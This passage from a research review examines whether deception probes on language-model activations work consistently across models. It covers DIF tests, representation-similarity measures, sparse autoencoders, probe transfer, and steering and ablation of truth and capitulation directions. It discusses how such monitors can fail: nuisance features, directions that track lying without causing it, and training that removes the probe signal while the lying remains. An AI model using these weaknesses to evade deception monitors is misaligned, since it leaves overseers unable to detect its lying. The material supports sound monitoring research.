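Only the first explanation is a fault in the probe, so researchers shouldn't delete flagged scenarios automatically. Maeda and Lu give the same advice for school exams. They trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 questions and checked which words drove the predictions. Many of those words reflected minor subtopics that the exams were supposed to cover, so deleting the questions would have made the exams less complete.

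Keeping the scenarios can also be risky if their effects cancel in the total score. If the probe flags fiction more readily in model A and business emails more readily in model B, the total scores may be comparable across the two models even though alarms on business emails are not. Researchers should report results separately for each kind of text on which the probe will be used.

### DIF between translations of a benchmark

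The largest DIF study with language models as test-takers compares languages instead of AI models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 open-weight models the same questions in several languages and recorded whether each answer was right. Because the study compares answers across languages, it doesn't directly measure how often probe scores have DIF, but it does show how unevenly a change of context can affect individual items.

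Dhar and colleagues used MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, a set of 400 general knowledge questions in seven languages. They estimated each question's difficulty in each language and chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They compared the remaining questions with the English versions and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

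On average, 48.3% of the tested questions on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU had significant DIF. The rates varied greatly by language, ranging on Global MMLU from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 log-odds on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU, compared with 0.82 in the sandbagging example. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so noise adds to them.

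These percentages leave out the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues selected for their stability. They tested 187 of MGSM's 250 questions, so 48.3% corresponds to about 36% of the whole benchmark if none of the anchors show DIF. They also chose the anchors using the same answers they used for the tests. Wallin and Huang explain that ordinary significance tests don't account for this selection, so the true error rate may differ from the nominal 5%.

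On Global MMLU, science and medical questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions in other subjects did. But science, technology and mathematics had the highest DIF rate of any subject area (45.1%), which is another reason not to rely on rank correlations.

Mechanistic Validity proposes that DIF on more than 20% of items indicates substantial non-invariance. Both translated benchmarks exceed that figure, but HarmBench exceeds it only without a correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, 94 of its items (24%) are flagged, and with it, 13 (3%) are. The share also depends on the sample size. A 20% limit is therefore hard to apply to probes unless researchers also set the correction, the anchors and the smallest difference that counts.

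## Shared features and probes carried from one model to another

Deception probes are more likely to measure the same construct in several models if those models represent most concepts in similar ways. Some researchers look for this similarity by comparing whole activation spaces or matching individual features. Others take a probe from one model and apply it to another, which gives the most direct evidence about a single concept such as deception.

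### Overall similarity between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) proposed that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when some learn from text and others from images. Its main evidence was neighbour overlap. For each item in a dataset, the researcher lists the k items with the most similar activations in each model and calculates how much the two lists overlap. Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities at once. Neither measure requires the models to share axes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that the trend was much clearer for neighbour overlap than for CKA, for which the original paper reported only "a very weak trend".

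CKA can also be high for models that have nothing in common. Suppose each model represents every one of n texts by d independent random numbers. Their CKA is about d ÷ (n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,000 numbers and 1,000 texts. The expected neighbour overlap is only k ÷ (n − 1), or 1% for k = 10. Real activations are less random than this, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the problem affects published comparisons. Wider models have more numbers per text, so their scores are inflated more. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which takes 1,536 comparisons for models with 32 and 48 layers, and report the highest result.

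To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the texts in one model, which destroys any real relationship, and repeat the calculation, including the choice of the best layers. They then count only the part of a score that exceeds what shuffled texts produce. After this correction, the growth in CKA with model size largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on how close they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the dispute by ranking such criteria from weak to strong. The original hypothesis is that models reach the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it, neighbour overlap, shows only one of the weakest kinds. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) also disputes how far models of different kinds of data converge.

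Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made the models less alike on this measure. Shared architecture probably explains much of the higher figure, and the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe may explain some of it. The trained models' similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

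A low CKA score is just as hard to interpret. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that CKA then depends on both which features each model has and how it packs them together. If two models have the same 1,000 features but pack them into 100 dimensions in unrelated random ways, their expected CKA is only about 0.09. In the paper's simulations, some pairs of systems that shared only some of their features scored higher than more compressed pairs with identical features.

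These measures can miss differences in how models represent deception, because CKA gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. If deception accounts for a thousandth of the variance, two models could represent it in completely different ways and their CKA would hardly change. The convergence hypothesis also faces philosophical objections. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that it risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) finds it unclear what the models are supposed to be converging to.

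### Matching individual features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks activations down into features. It learns a large dictionary of directions a₁, a₂ and so on, and approximates each activation x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

For any given text, nearly all the weights z are zero. Many features respond to a recognisable topic or type of word. To match features between two models, a researcher trains an SAE on each, runs the same texts through both and pairs the features whose weights correlate across texts. This avoids comparing directions between unrelated spaces. It also often shows more agreement than the raw activations do, as Bangachev and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found in trained models.

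Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, matched features between two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. Each model's dictionary had 131,072 features. About 11,000 pairs (8% of each dictionary) correlated at 0.7 or more, and about 27,000 (21%) correlated at 0.5 or more. The matches include features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs, comments in source code and milkvetch plants.

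Two separately developed embedding models can evidently share thousands of narrow features. But most of these features represent topics that are recognizable from a text's wording, whereas a lie may use the same words as an honest answer. Embedding models also don't write replies, so neither of these models can lie.

The theory behind the experiment suggests that rare concepts will be harder to match. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE of limited size recovers the features that are most common in its training text. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and embedding models agree better on common words than on rare ones. Ordinary text presumably contains few examples of a model concealing its own goal, so a deception feature could be missing from the list of matches even if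 both models have one.

SAEs trained on the same model also differ. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, varying only the amount of data, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A feature counted as shared only if the weights that detect it and the direction that represents it both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference feature. For one type of SAE, 2% of features were shared after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. For another type, 28% and 47% were shared. The SAEs reconstructed the activations about equally well long before their features matched.

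Since the underlying model never changed, none of these mismatches reflects a difference between models. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a study in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. But a later study they cite found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that reappear from run to run.

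A match rate of 8% between models therefore needs a baseline from within each model. Peng and colleagues provide a rough one, having found that 22% to 61% of features matched by correlation when they trained SAEs on different collections of text for the same model. Those dictionaries had only 16,384 features, and smaller dictionaries tend to contain features that are more common and more stable, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the 8%. It would be fairer to train two SAEs of the same size on each model and divide the match rate between models by the rate within them.

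*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching features by training one dictionary for four models at once. The models, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, have about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder, which converts activations into feature weights, and its own decoder, which converts them back. For each stretch of text, 128 features are selected jointly across the four models. Half the time during training, one randomly chosen model determines the selection for all four. Training also rewards reconstructing the other models' activations from one model's feature weights.

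The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate SAEs. When 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were the same across all four. The shared dictionary's feature weights correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separately trained SAEs that Ognev and colleagues matched after training.

This agreement is partly a result of the training objective, which pushes the encoders to select the same features. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. This method reconstructed the activations of Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer, slightly better than the model's own SAE did. However, the new encoder learns to match the features selected for the original models. Its success shows that the information behind those selections can be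 read from the new model, but doesn't show that the new model had formed the same features by itself.

Ognev and colleagues used stricter criteria to search for particular concepts. They took 13 families of concepts from earlier research and wrote eight matched pairs of texts for each. A feature passed only if it responded in the right direction in all four models and the other texts it responded to most strongly also fit the concept. Most candidates failed, often because they tracked a related topic. Six features passed, including some for positive and negative evaluation. Even shared features may function differently in different models. Scores for how features relate to a model's input and output had correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 across models.

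### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

A carried probe tests a chosen concept directly, without depending on whether an SAE happens to find it. To fit the map M from model B's activations to model A's, the researcher runs the same neutral texts through both models, subtracts each model's average activation and calculates two matrices, summing over the texts:

C = Σ x_A x_Bᵀ

G = Σ x_B x_Bᵀ

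C records how the two models' activations vary together, and G how B's activations vary among themselves. Ridge regression predicts A's activations from B's with a penalty r on large weights:

M = C (G + rI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. When r = 0, this is ordinary least squares, which can stretch, shrink or mix directions in any way that improves the fit.

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation or a reflection. It factorises C into U S Vᵀ, where U and V contain matching directions in A and B and S contains the strength of each match. The map is then

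M = U Vᵀ

Without S, weak matches count as much as strong ones, and the map preserves all lengths and angles within the space the neutral texts span. With 600 texts, that space has at most 599 dimensions out of several thousand. The map loses any part of a probe's direction that lies outside it.

The choice between Procrustes and ridge can change what a carried probe measures. If A's activations are a rotated copy of B's, Procrustes recovers the rotation exactly. Ridge also rotates each direction correctly but multiplies its length by v ÷ (v + r), where v is the amount of variation in neutral text along that direction and r is the ridge penalty. With r = 9, a topic direction with v = 100 keeps 92% of its length, and a truth direction with v = 1 keeps 10%. A probe that weights truth ten times as heavily as topic in A would therefore give them almost equal weight in B when carried over by ridge.

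### How much of a probe's accuracy survives

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) carried probes between six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two from Qwen, two from Gemma, and one each from the Llama and OLMo families. This gives 30 ordered pairs, since carrying a probe from A to B differs from carrying it from B to A. They fitted Procrustes maps on 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, 60% of the way through each model's layers.

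They measured success as the share of above-chance AUROC that a carried probe keeps relative to a refitted one:

(carried AUROC − 0.5) ÷ (refitted AUROC − 0.5)

The table gives their results for mean-difference probes. The AUROCs are medians over the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models, and the last column covers the 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo.

| What the probe distinguishes | Carried AUROC | Refitted AUROC | Share kept, 12 pairs | Share kept, 18 pairs |
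|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe requests and safe ones that look unsafe (XSTest) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard and easy mathematics problems | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The probes for properties of the input kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC, and the truth probes kept about 86%. Logistic regression trained in the target model separated true from false answers better than the mean difference did, and the carried truth probe kept only 74% of the logistic regression probe's above-chance AUROC.

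Vocabulary explains only part of this success. On a set of jailbreak-related requests, two text classifiers that never saw the models' activations had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.95 for carried probes. Alpman and Altun also wrote 100 harmless prompts on topics such as cybersecurity and medicine, using words that might trigger an alarm. The text classifiers wrongly flagged 22% and 43% of these prompts, and the carried probe flagged none. Alpman and Altun matched prompt lengths in the main tests, so length alone can't explain the results either.

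Researchers can also judge a transferred probe by how many labelled examples they would need to train an equally good one in the new model. The number was at most four for XSTest, 19 for harmful requests, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for mathematics. Transferring a probe that retains a high share of its AUROC may therefore save only a few dozen labels. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe in the new model whenever the original texts are available.

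Logistic regression probes transferred less well on most tasks, with AUROCs of 0.91 on XSTest and 0.70 on mathematics. They put more weight on directions along which activations vary little, because small differences there can separate the training classes, but those directions correspond less closely between models. For TruthfulQA, moving from an intermediate probe to the pure mean difference lowered the refitted probe's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised the carried probe's from 0.81 to 0.82. Alpman and Altun note that this agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's transfer results. The probe that performs best within a model may therefore be a poor choice for comparing models.

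### When models disagree about the label

The results were worse for sycophancy, where the label depends on what the model does. A prompt counted as positive if the model changed its answer to match the user's view. Across 12 pairs among four models, logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.82 when refitted and 0.62 when carried from one model to another. For mean-difference probes, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

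To find the cause, Alpman and Altun also compared the original probe's scores in model A with model B's labels. This measures the effect of different labels without moving the probe. The table shows the average AUROCs of mean-difference probes on prompts where the user's view contradicted both models' own answers.

| Probe and activations | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A's probe in A | A's behaviour | 0.913 |
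| A's probe in A | B's behaviour | 0.800 |
| A's probe carried into B | B's behaviour | 0.798 |
| Refitted probe in B | B's behaviour | 0.913 |

Changing the labels accounts for 0.113 of the total loss of 0.115, or 98%. The two models behaved alike on 70% of these prompts, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.26. A carried probe may therefore have a low AUROC because the models give in to the user on different prompts, even if they represent sycophancy in the same way.

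This finding is fragile. It comes from 32 claims and four models, and the confidence interval for the loss from moving the probe runs from −0.045 to 0.043. Across all 300 test prompts, disagreement about labels explained only 31% of the loss. For logistic probes, it explained about half even on the shared prompts.

The table also supports a less favourable interpretation, that the carried probe may detect something about the prompts that makes any model likely to give in, such as how plausible the user's claim sounds. That would be a shared construct, but it would not be sycophancy in B. A probe that detected B's decision to give in should predict B's behaviour better from B's activations than from A's. The carried probe scored 0.798 on B's activations and 0.800 on A's, although the refitted probe shows that B's activations contain more information about that behaviour.

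### Why a closer map can carry a probe worse

Alpman and Altun found that Procrustes carried probes better than five alternative maps that predicted A's activations more accurately. The alternatives included ridge regression and small neural networks. With 600 neutral sentences, all five matched held-out neutral activations better, with average cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60 for Procrustes. But their average AUROC over the four main tasks was 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for Procrustes. With 20,000 sentences, ridge explained 66% of the variance in neutral activations and Procrustes, after rescaling, explained 41%. Procrustes still transferred probes better, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.87 for ridge.

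The uneven shrinkage in the earlier example explains this. In the 20,000 sentences, 97% of the variance lay in the top quarter of directions, but the probe for mathematical difficulty had 40% of its squared length outside that quarter, and the truth probe had 20%. Ridge shrank the bottom quarter of directions about seven times as much as the top quarter, because errors in the bottom quarter hardly affect the fit to neutral text. A good fit to neutral text is therefore not enough to validate a map, and researchers should also test it on concepts whose labels are known in both models.

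The choice of neutral text also affects probe performance. Replacing the 600 reading-comprehension sentences with unlabelled texts similar to those in each test raised the average AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90, and from 0.81 to 0.86 on TruthfulQA. Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA came from using the same question template. For a probe that detects attempts to override a model's instructions, neutral text that mixed prose, code, dialogue and several languages raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89.

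Alarm thresholds also need to be set on text similar to the text being tested. Alpman and Altun set a 5% false-alarm threshold on harmless prompts from one dataset and applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest. The carried probe flagged 31% of those prompts and the refitted probe flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the change of text. When they set the threshold on other safe XSTest prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to 5%. At that rate, the carried mean-difference probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts and the refitted one caught 86%, but the carried logistic probe caught only 51%.

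### Truth scores within and between model families

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence that truth probes transfer between models. The researchers studied attention heads, the components of each layer that collect information from earlier tokens. For every head, they trained a probe to distinguish answers that fit a given context from invented ones, and called the probe's accuracy the head's Truth Score. They correlated these scores between models, pairing heads in the same position.

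Within a family, the scores were very similar, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.98 between language models and their descendants that can also process images. When the models were probed with different datasets, correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64 within the Vicuna family, but only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B. Choi and colleagues conclude that truthful heads are specific to a lineage. Fine-tuning changes the weights of attention heads very little, so we would expect descendants to inherit the truthful heads.

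The near-zero correlation between families is weak evidence against a shared concept of truth. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 in Vicuna has no particular relation to head 5 in Mistral. Both models could represent truth equally well in heads with different numbers. In addition, a Truth Score measures a probe's accuracy, so two heads can have the same score while their probes point in different directions.

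Given the results within families, a deception probe's transfer between a base model and five of its fine-tunes is closer to one successful test than to five. Alpman and Altun's pairs from different families are more informative, although the 30 pairs come from only six models and so aren't 30 independent tests.

### What a high AUROC after transfer leaves open

A carried probe with a high AUROC has ranked the texts correctly in the new model, but its scores may still have a different unit and zero point. For example, the best overall scale for Alpman and Altun's Procrustes map was 0.77 with 600 neutral sentences and 0.66 with 20,000. Applying the second scale instead of the first would by itself make the probe's scores about 14% smaller, but neither scale would affect AUROC.

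Researchers can test the loadings and intercepts of carried probes the same way they test those of refitted probes, but the map may affect the result. If a Procrustes map has the wrong overall scale, the loadings of all four probes change by the same factor, and the metric test can't detect that change. A ridge map shrinks some directions more than others, so it can make the loadings unequal even when the two models represent the concept the same way.

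A probe also takes its nuisances along. Suppose the direction in A is w = u + αv, where u responds to deception and v to role-play. The carried direction in B is

Mᵀw = Mᵀu + α · Mᵀv

If role-play accompanies deception in the test texts for both models, detecting role-play helps the carried probe succeed. Rift's transfer results partly collapsed once prompt lengths were matched, which shows how serious this kind of nuisance can be. Alpman and Altun averaged carried probes from different model families and closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap to refitted probes on three tasks. However, averaging cancels only the errors peculiar to one model, so any nuisance that all the models share remains.

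A high AUROC also doesn't show that the models use the same direction. On the mathematics problems, the carried and refitted directions were about 83 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.13), yet the carried probe kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC. Some of that angle comes from noise and from dimensions that the neutral sentences don't cover. After Alpman and Altun corrected for both, the cosines were 0.63 for harmful requests, 0.51 for XSTest, 0.37 for TruthfulQA and 0.21 for mathematics. Unrelated directions would have cosines near 0, so these are clearly related, but they are far from identical.

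Transfer may not require a general correspondence between the two spaces. Alpman and Altun also trained a regression on B's activations to predict the scores that A's probe gave to unlabelled texts, without mapping any other part of A's activations. On texts similar to the test set, the regression did as well as Procrustes, with an average AUROC of 0.90. A probe carried from A to B can therefore succeed on a property that B never uses.

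A transfer study would be more informative about deception if it also carried probes for length, role-play and an unrelated topic through the same map. If they all keep 95% of their above-chance AUROC, the same figure for the deception probe is unremarkable. It would also help to report results separately for texts on which one model lies and the other is honest. A probe that has only picked up a property of the text will give similar scores in both models, but a deception probe should score higher in the model that is lying.

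## Testing whether the direction affects behaviour in the same way

A deception direction could help produce lies in model A but be a by-product in model B that doesn't affect its answers. The scores could still pass every invariance test, because they only measure what the activations contain. To find out whether a model uses a direction, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

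Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that within one model, a large change in a probe's score need not bring a large change in behaviour. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe's direction into features. Gradients indicated that some of the features with the most weight in the probe also strongly affected the model's answer. Removing 16 of those changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, although it moved the probe's score about five times as much as removing the first 16 did. Removing random features changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller on held-out statements (12% compared with 8.5%).

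### Steering and ablation

Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model is running:

x′ = x + a · ‖x‖ · w

Here w has a length of 1, ‖x‖ is the length of the activation vector, and a is the strength. Ablation removes the direction:

x′ = x − (w · x) w

After ablation, w · x′ is zero for every text, so a probe along w gives them all the same score.

Steering shows whether a direction can change behaviour, and ablation shows whether behaviour depends on the direction. The results can differ. If a model holds the same information along a second direction, ablating the first may not change behaviour, even though steering along it does.

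The token position where a probe works best may not yield the best steering direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that probes for unprompted deception worked best on the response tokens. At the last token of the prompt, their AUROC was only 0.60, yet directions taken from that token steered best. A researcher who tests only one position in each model could therefore mistake a difference in the best position for a difference in how the models use the concept.

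### Controls for comparing models

A strong enough push will change almost any behaviour, so the pushes have to be equally disruptive in every model. Using the same strength a does not ensure this. Sadeghi and Becker found that a strength of 0.1 disturbed Gemma-3-12B about 100 times as much as the other two models they tested, whose activations are far smaller. They therefore measure the side effect on 200 neutral sentences:

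K = average of Σ p₀ · ln(p₀ ÷ p₁)

The sum runs over all next tokens, and p₀ and p₁ are a token's probabilities without and with steering. K is zero if steering doesn't change these probabilities. They compare all directions at the same small K within each model, and at similar values across models. Matching the side effects on neutral text prevents a direction from appearing more effective just because it disturbs the model more, though it doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task itself.

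The effect of steering with a direction should be compared with the effect of random directions in the same model, because even a random push can change behaviour. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steering against fabrication turned 86% to 97% of a small set of fabricated responses into honest ones, but six random directions did so 35% of the time on average. Each model needs its own comparison because some are more easily affected by random pushes than others. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models between Chinese and English, found that random pushes made some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English.

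Incoherent output must not count as a success. Rift's readable deception direction seemed to turn all eight honest answers into lies, but Nyoma found no successes when a success required a specific, plausible false answer.

When steering fails to change behaviour, that result also needs checking. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) drew no causal conclusion from steering because a test of the steering method itself changed none of 400 answers. A null result in model B means little unless another intervention of the same kind works in that model. The behaviour must also be able to change in the direction being tested. One of the models that Jayabahu steered already lied to rivals every time, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in honesty.

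### The best probe is not the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They asked whether the direction that reads a concept best also steers it best. All their directions come from one formula, up to length:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w is the mean difference. As λ shrinks, w becomes a covariance-adjusted discriminant, which gives less weight to axes along which texts of the same class vary a lot.

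The best direction for telling true statements from false ones can differ from the best direction for changing the model's answer. In an invented example, true statements average 1 higher than false ones on each of two axes, but the variance within each class is 9 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The discriminant weights the axes 1/9 and 1, and its AUROC is 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the mean difference. But if the model's answer depends equally on both axes, a push along the discriminant changes the answer less than an equally large push along the mean difference, because it barely shifts the activation along the first axis.

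Probing worked best when λ was about one to three times the average variance within classes, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference gave AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. A direction at or near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. In Gemma, the mean difference was almost useless as a truth probe (AUROC 0.60) but still steered the model.

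The size of a steering effect can change with the prompt, so it is weak evidence that truth matters more to one model's answers than to another's. At similar side effects, steering with the mean difference moved the truthfulness margin by 0.33 in LLaMA, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt and slightly changed its format, the effect fell to 0.25 in LLaMA and 0.19 in Gemma, making Gemma's effect the smaller of the two.

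### Carrying probes and steering vectors between models

Carrying a probe from model A to model B requires a different map from carrying a steering vector. The probe uses a map M from B to A, so its direction w in A becomes Mᵀw in B. A steering vector v is a movement in A's space, so it requires a map N from A to B. Adding v to an activation x in A moves its counterpart in B from Nx + c to Nx + Nv + c, so the carried steering vector is Nv.

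Suppose B's first axis is ten times as long as A's and the second is the same. A steering vector of (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B, because the same change covers ten times the distance along the stretched axis. Probe weights of (1, 1) become (0.1, 1), because a smaller weight on that axis now gives the same score. The two directions were identical in A but are about 79 degrees apart in B. If B were only a rotated copy of A, they would still be identical.

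Using the wrong rule can make a transfer fail. Probes transferred to Gemma with the correct rule kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. Probes transferred with the rule for steering vectors kept at most 17%.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts and tested both concepts on six ordered pairs of models, for 12 cases in total. Probes carried over to the target model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe. Mean differences carried over in the same way kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller percentage than the corresponding probe did.

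Before running the experiment, they decided to call a role strongly shared if the carried direction kept at least 80%, and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure fell between the two limits. In two sentiment cases, both roles were strongly shared. Only one case, truthfulness carried from LLaMA to Gemma, was strongly shared for the probe and weakly shared for steering. The results suggest, but don't establish, that models share a direction's role in reading a concept more than its role in changing it.

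Part of the gap comes from a ceiling effect. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and its carried version loses a third of the distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations. The AUROC falls only to about 0.90, so the carried probe keeps about 84% of the original's margin above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker used that distance instead of AUROC, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it and beat steering in nine cases instead of 11. The comparison with steering is still approximate, because the probe figure measures class separation and the steering figure measures a change in behaviour.

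The maps may also explain some of the steering loss. They accounted for 48% to 70% of the variance in held-out neutral text but only 13% to 47% in the concept texts. The 12 cases aren't independent, because they involve only three models.

A third concept, whether the model can reach the right answer to a question, gives somewhat stronger evidence because its probes scored further below the maximum. Carried probes kept 82% to 92% of the distance between classes, but carried steering vectors had only 30% to 79% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. Sadeghi and Becker measured this effect by how often the model switched from an unstable wrong answer to "I don't know". They had not set a hypothesis for this comparison in advance.

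Steering a model with a direction carried over from another model can still be useful. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) carried a direction for step-by-step reasoning from Qwen1.5-14B to Qwen1.5-7B and raised the smaller model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 8.0% to 20.1%. But both models belong to the same family, and the researchers tuned the steering strength on a development set.

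### Ablating a capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested whether models use a direction for giving in to a user. They asked eight models trivia questions and then objected to the answers, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A model capitulated if it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The models were five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion.

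In each model, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations between giving in and holding firm on the same question. They considered a direction usable if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70 and clearly above the AUROC for shuffled labels. Only the three largest models had usable directions: Qwen-7B (0.778), Qwen-14B (0.720) and Llama-8B (0.710). The other five scored between 0.569 and 0.678. They then ablated the direction at every layer in three models.

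| Model | Probe AUROC | Change in capitulation, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen-7B, ablating the direction reduced capitulation from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of about a quarter. The model rarely refused to commit to an answer, with or without ablation, so the drop means it kept more of its correct answers. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts whether a direction affects behaviour.

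Three models provide only weak support for that rule. The interval for Qwen-1.5B includes −4.8, so the direction in that model might affect behaviour as much as the one in Qwen-7B. Qwen-1.5B also served as the negative control, but a random direction in Qwen-7B would have been a better one. Qwen-14B would have provided a fourth point, but the researchers postponed its ablation to stay within their budget. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a direction has much effect on behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that detects made-up names with an AUROC of 1.000 but barely steers the model.

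The contrast between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B is better supported. Both directions passed the same test as probes, but the effects of removing them differed by about 6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 1 to 11. Llama may not rely on its capitulation direction. Alternatively, its probe, with an AUROC of 0.710, may be a poor estimate of the direction Llama actually uses, in which case ablation would have missed most of that direction. Llama also fell into repetitive loops in 13% of its replies during this experiment. This happened equally often with and without ablation, so it shouldn't bias the comparison, but it makes the result less representative of how Llama normally behaves.

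### Does the same construct require the same causal role?

On one view, two models share a deception construct only if the direction plays the same causal role in both. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable representation may have no causal connection to a model's outputs, and treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone. If a direction contributes to lying in model A but only accompanies it in model B, calling both "the deception direction" hides an important difference. The probe's score may also be a less reliable sign of lying in B, because B could start lying without activating the direction.

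The opposing view is that a measure only has to track the concept. A thermometer tracks a room's temperature even though warming the thermometer does not warm the room. The measurement model likewise requires deception to affect the probe's score, but does not require the score to affect deception. This holds even under a causal definition of deception, such as one based on whether the prospect of misleading the recipient contributed to the model's preference for an answer (*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, 2026). A probe could track that process accurately without reading any of the activations that drive it.

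A causal effect also does not establish what a direction means. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a direction that raised a model's faithfulness to its sources from 76% to 93%. One end of the direction corresponded to words such as "according" and the other to words such as "despite" and "unfortunately". The paper concludes that the direction encodes a contrast between reporting a source and distancing oneself from it, rather than faithfulness as a value. Two models could therefore respond to steering in the same way without sharing the concept the researcher had in mind.

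The tracking view seems right when a probe is used for measurement, since neither metric nor scalar invariance requires the score to cause behaviour. But it doesn't support claims about how models produce deception.

| Use of the probe | Must the direction affect behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Raising an alarm in one model | No, if the score tracks deception on the monitored text |
| Comparing the effects of a system prompt, or ranking models | No, but the scores need equal units, and for ranking also equal zero points |
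| Reducing deception by steering or ablation | Yes, in every model where the developer intervenes |
| Claiming that models deceive through the same mechanism | Yes, and the effects must be similar and specific to deception |
| Training a model to have low deception scores | Yes, because training could otherwise remove the by-product and leave the lying |

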